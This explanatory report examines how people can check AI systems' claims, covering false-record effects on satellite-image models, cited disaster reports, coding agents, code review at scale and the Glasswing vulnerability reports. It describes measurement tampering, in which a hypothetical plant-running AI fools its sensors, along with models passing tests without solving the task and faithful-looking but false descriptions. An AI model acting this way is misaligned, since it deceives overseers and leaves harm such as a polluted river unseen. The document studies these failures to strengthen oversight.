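Records could also make a model ignore what was plainly visible. Li asked models whether an image contained features that people had confirmed were absent, and gave them a false record of each feature. The table shows how often the models correctly answered "no".

| Model | No records | False record added | Records of visible features withheld |
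|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| InternVL3 | 75.8% | 62.3% | 90.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 87.8% | 36.8% | 91.3% |

A simple filter restored the models' accuracy, while telling them to trust the image for visible things did not. The filter removed records of things like roads and runways and kept those about names and functions, which preserved about 85% of the benefit on the land-use questions. It kept most false records away from the models but didn't make them better at resolving a conflict. False records of car parks still got through because OpenStreetMap lists car parks as amenities, and those records fooled the models 83% to 92% of the time.

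The experiment tested only models, but a person can use the same distinction when choosing a second source. A map record is good evidence of what a building is for, while the image is better evidence of whether the building is there. A missing record is weak evidence that something was absent. In a small check, 93.9% of the features that volunteers added to the map after an image was taken were already visible in that image.

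A model can also give the right answer and support it with a false description. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a model describing a swing-like structure with a triangular roof that isn't in the image. They trained a detector on about 43,000 examples labelled by a majority vote of three other models. If the detector finds a false description behind a right answer during training, the main model has to rewrite the description and keep the answer. This improved average accuracy on four benchmarks by up to 11.6 points. Those benchmarks measure only whether the answers were right, so they can't show how much an overseer can trust the descriptions.

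### Reports that point to parts of an image

*DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes disaster reports from two satellite images, one from before the event and one after. Specialised programs outline buildings, roads, fields and water in both images and match the outlines that overlap. The system then lists what has changed, and a language model writes separate claims, each linked to the relevant outlines. The same model then gives each claim a confidence score, using only the claim and the two images. Claims that score below 0.7 are left out of the list that the final report cites.

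In one flood example, the report stated that a body of water had grown to 2.2 times its earlier size. The citation linked to two outlines, one of 79,039 pixels and one of 173,648. Anyone can check the ratio by dividing the two numbers, but checking that both outlines contain only water takes someone who can read the images.

Poorly aligned images could cause a different error. The system treats an object as gone if its two outlines have an intersection over union (IoU, the shared area divided by the combined area) below 0.3. Suppose a square building is ten metres wide and one image is shifted by six metres. The outlines then share 40 square metres out of a combined 160, so the IoU is 0.25. The system would record that one building had disappeared and another had appeared. The second step might catch this error, but a reader who saw only the two outlines could take them as proof that the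 building had gone.

A language model scored the reports against reference descriptions on a scale from 0 to 5. DisasterAgent's reports averaged 2.87, while the model it uses averaged 1.88 when working alone. An existing agent with the same image-reading programs scored 2.36. Without the checked claims, DisasterAgent's score fell to 2.58, so the claims seem to make the reports more accurate, but reports that average 2.87 could still contain many mistakes.

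On one set of 2,004 image pairs, 94.9% of the reports cited at least one checked claim, and on another set of 988, 85.3% did. The reports averaged only 3.4 and 1.9 such citations, respectively, so other statements may have had none. These figures measure how often the citations were present, not how often they were right or whether people could use them to catch a false statement.

### When the sensor no longer reflects the world

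Suppose an AI system runs a factory's water treatment, and three sensors at the outlet measure pollution. The system can lower the readings by cleaning the water, or by running clean water past the sensors and sending the dirty water out through another pipe. In the second case, an expert would read the data correctly, the three sensors would agree, and the raw data would match the report, but the river would still be polluted.

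This is *measurement tampering*, in which a system changes the measurements without achieving the result they are supposed to indicate. The overseer needs a measurement that the system can't control or predict, such as a river sample taken at a random time, rather than a fourth sensor at the same outlet.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, provides four collections of text examples for testing whether a detector can recognise measurement tampering. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. In one collection, set in a simulated vault, sensors indicate whether a diamond is still there. The detector has to distinguish real successes from tampering among examples in which every measurement is favourable.

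The detector starts from a language model that can already predict the measurements accurately. To predict that every sensor will show the diamond in place after someone has stolen it, the model may need to represent the tampering internally. The researchers tried to use this information to distinguish tampering from cases where the diamond is really there. Their methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the collections, but they still made mistakes.

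The researchers built the tampering into the examples, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a detector would work against an AI system that had found its own way to fool the sensors. They suggest training a system that acts in an environment and measuring more directly whether overseers get the result they want. They also call for more and better benchmarks.

Even an imperfect detector could help the factory's overseer decide when to pay for a river sample. The overseer should still take some samples on randomly chosen days without an alarm, to estimate how often the detector misses tampering.

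## Codebases: tests, reproductions and human review

Like the relief agency's radar image, code takes training to read, but a reviewer can run it. If a model claims that a program crashes when it opens an empty file, the reviewer can give it an empty file and see whether it crashes. That takes seconds, and the reviewer doesn't have to trust the model or understand the rest of the codebase.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

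A model can support a claim about code by citing a file and line number. It can also supply a *test*, a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For some code, it can supply a *machine-checked proof*, a mathematical argument that the code meets a written specification. A program verifies every step of the proof.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
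|---|---|---|
| File and line number | The code in question exists at that place | What the code does when it runs with everything else |
| Passing test | The code gave the expected result on this input | Every other input, and whether the expected result was right |
| Failing test that reproduces a bug | The code gives a result that differs from the expected one | Whether the expectation was right, and whether the input could occur in practice |
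| Machine-checked proof | The code meets the specification for every input the specification covers | Whether the specification describes what people need |

A failing test is a good way to support a claim that something exists, such as "this function has a bug". The same test can also help check the repair, since it should fail on the old code and pass on the new.

"This change breaks nothing" is an absence claim, and passing tests support it only for the cases they cover. The rule of three doesn't apply to these tests, because whoever writes a test chooses its input rather than sampling it at random. We therefore can't use the rule to conclude from 212 passing tests that the failure rate is below 1.4%. The tests may all miss the one kind of input that fails, and Wen and colleagues found that a model can learn to pass simple tests without solving the problem. *Human oversight of agentic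 systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Some of them still treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

A proof can establish that a program never does something, which no number of ordinary tests can do when the possible inputs are endless. But somebody has to write the specification, and a reviewer has to read it and judge whether it is complete.

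### A broken caller that no test covers

Suppose an online shop's `discount_rate` function returns a customer's discount as a percentage, such as 15. An AI agent changes it to return a fraction, such as 0.15. The agent searches the shop's main program for code that calls the function, finds the basket, the checkout page and the confirmation email, and corrects all three. It updates the tests to match, and all 212 pass. A reviewer reads every changed line and finds no mistake.

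The shop also has a script that bills business customers once a month. It sits in a separate folder that the agent didn't search, it has no tests, and it still expects a percentage. For a $200 order with a 15% discount, it used to calculate

200 × (100 − 15)/100 = $170

After the change, it calculates

200 × (100 − 0.15)/100 = $199.70

The script doesn't crash, so the first person to notice may be a customer who has overpaid by $29.70.

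The 212 passing tests were accurate for the cases they covered. A proof that `discount_rate` always returns a number between 0 and 1 would also have been correct, but the bills would still have been wrong. To catch the error, the proof would have had to cover the final amount on each bill. A test that runs the billing script on the $200 order and checks that the result is $170 would expose the error, but only someone who knows about the script could write it.

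The agent's list of callers was complete only for the part of the codebase it searched. A reviewer could ask which folders the search covered, then search the others for the function's name. This is much quicker than reading the whole codebase, though it can miss code that builds the name at runtime.

Reviewers sometimes look beyond the changed lines. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on changes by AI agents and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The odds of a comment doing so were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed many references. But many of these comments may suggest a function to reuse, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers find a broken caller.

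### Confident reviewers who tested the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversee a coding agent on six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, an error that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

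Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had tried to check the code, but many got no further than the early steps.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
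| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that result | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps.

In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants who asked the agent to "check" its code couldn't tell whether it had tried that combination. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

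Tasks in which people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the gap doesn't measure how much more checking they did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is weak evidence.

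The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong. Ordinary reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback. The researchers planted the defects in small, unfamiliar tasks, and the success rate ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence of how well professional reviewers do on code they know.

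### AI reviewers and patches that pass the tests

Software teams increasingly ask a second model to review code before they accept it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested such reviewers on 90 *patches*, or proposed fixes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All of them had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. After running stricter tests and rechecking every result, the researchers classified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

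Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests, but had no access to the stricter tests or the official fix.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
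|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. It rejected few correct patches, so its rejections were much more informative than its acceptances. When the models rejected a wrong patch, they usually also named the defect that the stricter test had exposed, which gives a person something specific to check.

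If one patch in six is wrong, having Opus review patches at high effort would lower the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%. That may well be worth the price of about 12 cents a review. Repeating a review would probably add little, because Opus gave the same verdict in all 20 reviews that the researchers repeated.

The 45% may overstate how often the reviewer was mistaken. Another model judged that the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and clearly required it for only six. The reviewers accepted a smaller share of those six, but six patches are too few to give a reliable rate. Without the 32 disputed patches, the study can't establish that more effort reduced mistakes.

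Opus also seemed to have memorized many of Django's official fixes. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the reports didn't contain. In reviews where it appeared to rely on memorized fixes, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder patches could explain some of this difference. The model would not have memorized a company's private code in the same way, so the results may not apply to such code.

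### A company where review fell behind

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the codebase that colleagues can inspect before it is merged, or accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

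By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
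| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a request without comment may have read the code carefully and found no problem, or may not have read it at all, and the company's records don't show which.

Despite these changes, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the new code had often broken the product in obvious ways, people would probably have undone more of it.

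A flat revert rate is weaker evidence about errors that are hard to notice. Developers revert a change only after someone finds a problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 4% of them with a serious defect, and its developers revert a quarter of the defective ones. That is ten reverts, or 1% of all changes, and 30 defective changes remain. If the company later merges 3,100 changes a month, 8% of them defective, and its developers catch and revert only one in eight of those, it has 31 reverts, still 1%, but 217 defective changes remain.

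These numbers are invented, and quality at the company may have stayed the same. The revert rate would look the same whether or not it had. A company could find out by having experts thoroughly review a random sample of merged changes from before and after, or by tracing each later failure back to the change that caused it.

The evidence on bug fixes is also mixed. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were repairing new AI-written code or clearing a backlog of old bugs. In the discount example, the change to `discount_rate` might stay in place permanently while a colleague in another department repairs the billing script. That would count as neither a revert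 nor a bug fix by the developer who made the change.

### Counting reviews in public projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular public projects on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the rest, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both people and AI, and 10% had only people.

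Within the same projects, it is less clear than these figures suggest that people inspect AI-written code less than other code. In projects that received both AI and human requests, 71% of the AI requests had a recorded review, compared with 65% of the human ones. People took part in reviewing about 30% of all requests in each group, but in different ways. Of the reviewed requests, 8% of the AI ones had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of the human ones. About a quarter of people's comments on AI requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% on human requests.

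Recorded reviews are a poor measure of checking because they can understate or overstate it. Duma and colleagues counted a request without comments as unreviewed, so they missed people who read the code and approved it silently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all requests had such an approval. But a comment as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counted as a human review.

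Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that human review of AI pull requests in public projects had increased. The share of merged AI pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to close to the share for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. But the comparison between AI and human pull requests reverses depending on whether the developer who asked the agent for the change counts as an independent reviewer or as the author.

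The information an author provides with a change can matter as much as the number of people who review it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it came with a clear reason, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer for it later. If these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them.

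### Security flaws that arrive faster than people can check them

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search widely used software for security flaws. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has assessed it. Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually, had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of these entries by the security company VulnCheck.

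| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The gap between candidates and fixes is widening. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the number of candidates rose by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, and the number of fixes in the ledger by 15.

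Checking was slow even before the reports reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate". By early October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore began offering a scanner whose findings maintainers assess themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

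Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and still had nine to assess. Of the 25 he had assessed, 76% were false alarms.

Findings that had already been through outside review did far better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside security firms examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious and the reviewed ones therefore aren't a random sample. Curl is also only one project, and its results may be unusual.

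### Making the claimant reproduce the flaw

A maintainer who is told only that an oversized header can overwrite memory has to find the relevant code, work out whether such a header can reach it, and try to trigger the fault. A claimant who supplies a working reproduction, such as a file and a command that make the program fail, has already done most of this work.

Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 25 are genuine, and a maintainer needs two hours to investigate each one. The maintainer spends 200 hours in total, 150 of them on false alarms. If the project accepts only reports with a working reproduction, the claimant has to try to trigger all 100 faults first. Suppose the claimant reproduces 20 of the genuine faults and none of the others. The maintainer then receives 20 reports and can confirm them in five hours, at 15 minutes each. The requirement shifts work from maintainers,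 many of whom are volunteers, to claimants such as AI companies, which can run the 100 attempts on their own computers.

Under this rule, the maintainer never hears about the other five genuine flaws. Some faults are hard to reproduce on demand because they appear only with rare timing or on particular hardware. A project could accept reports of such faults separately and give them lower priority.

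Reproducing a bug doesn't show that it is a security flaw. A script might cause a real crash by passing data directly to an internal function that an attacker couldn't reach. The maintainer still has to check that the script starts from something an attacker could control, and should run it on an isolated machine because it is code from a stranger.

Confirming a flaw is also much less work than fixing it. The maintainer has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. The 4,866 reported findings without a recorded fix may be at any of these stages. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, so most of the confirmed flaws had no recorded fix. Many reports were also recent, since Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger in the previous eight weeks.

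The ledger also misses some fixes. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched flaws on the day the ledger showed 217. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither figure includes flaws that partner companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own software and fixed without announcing them. A duplicate may also be a genuine flaw that somebody else reported first, rather than a false alarm. The number of fixes doesn't show how many claims somebody has tried to reproduce or how many of those attempts succeeded, and one would need to know both to learn how many of the claims are true.
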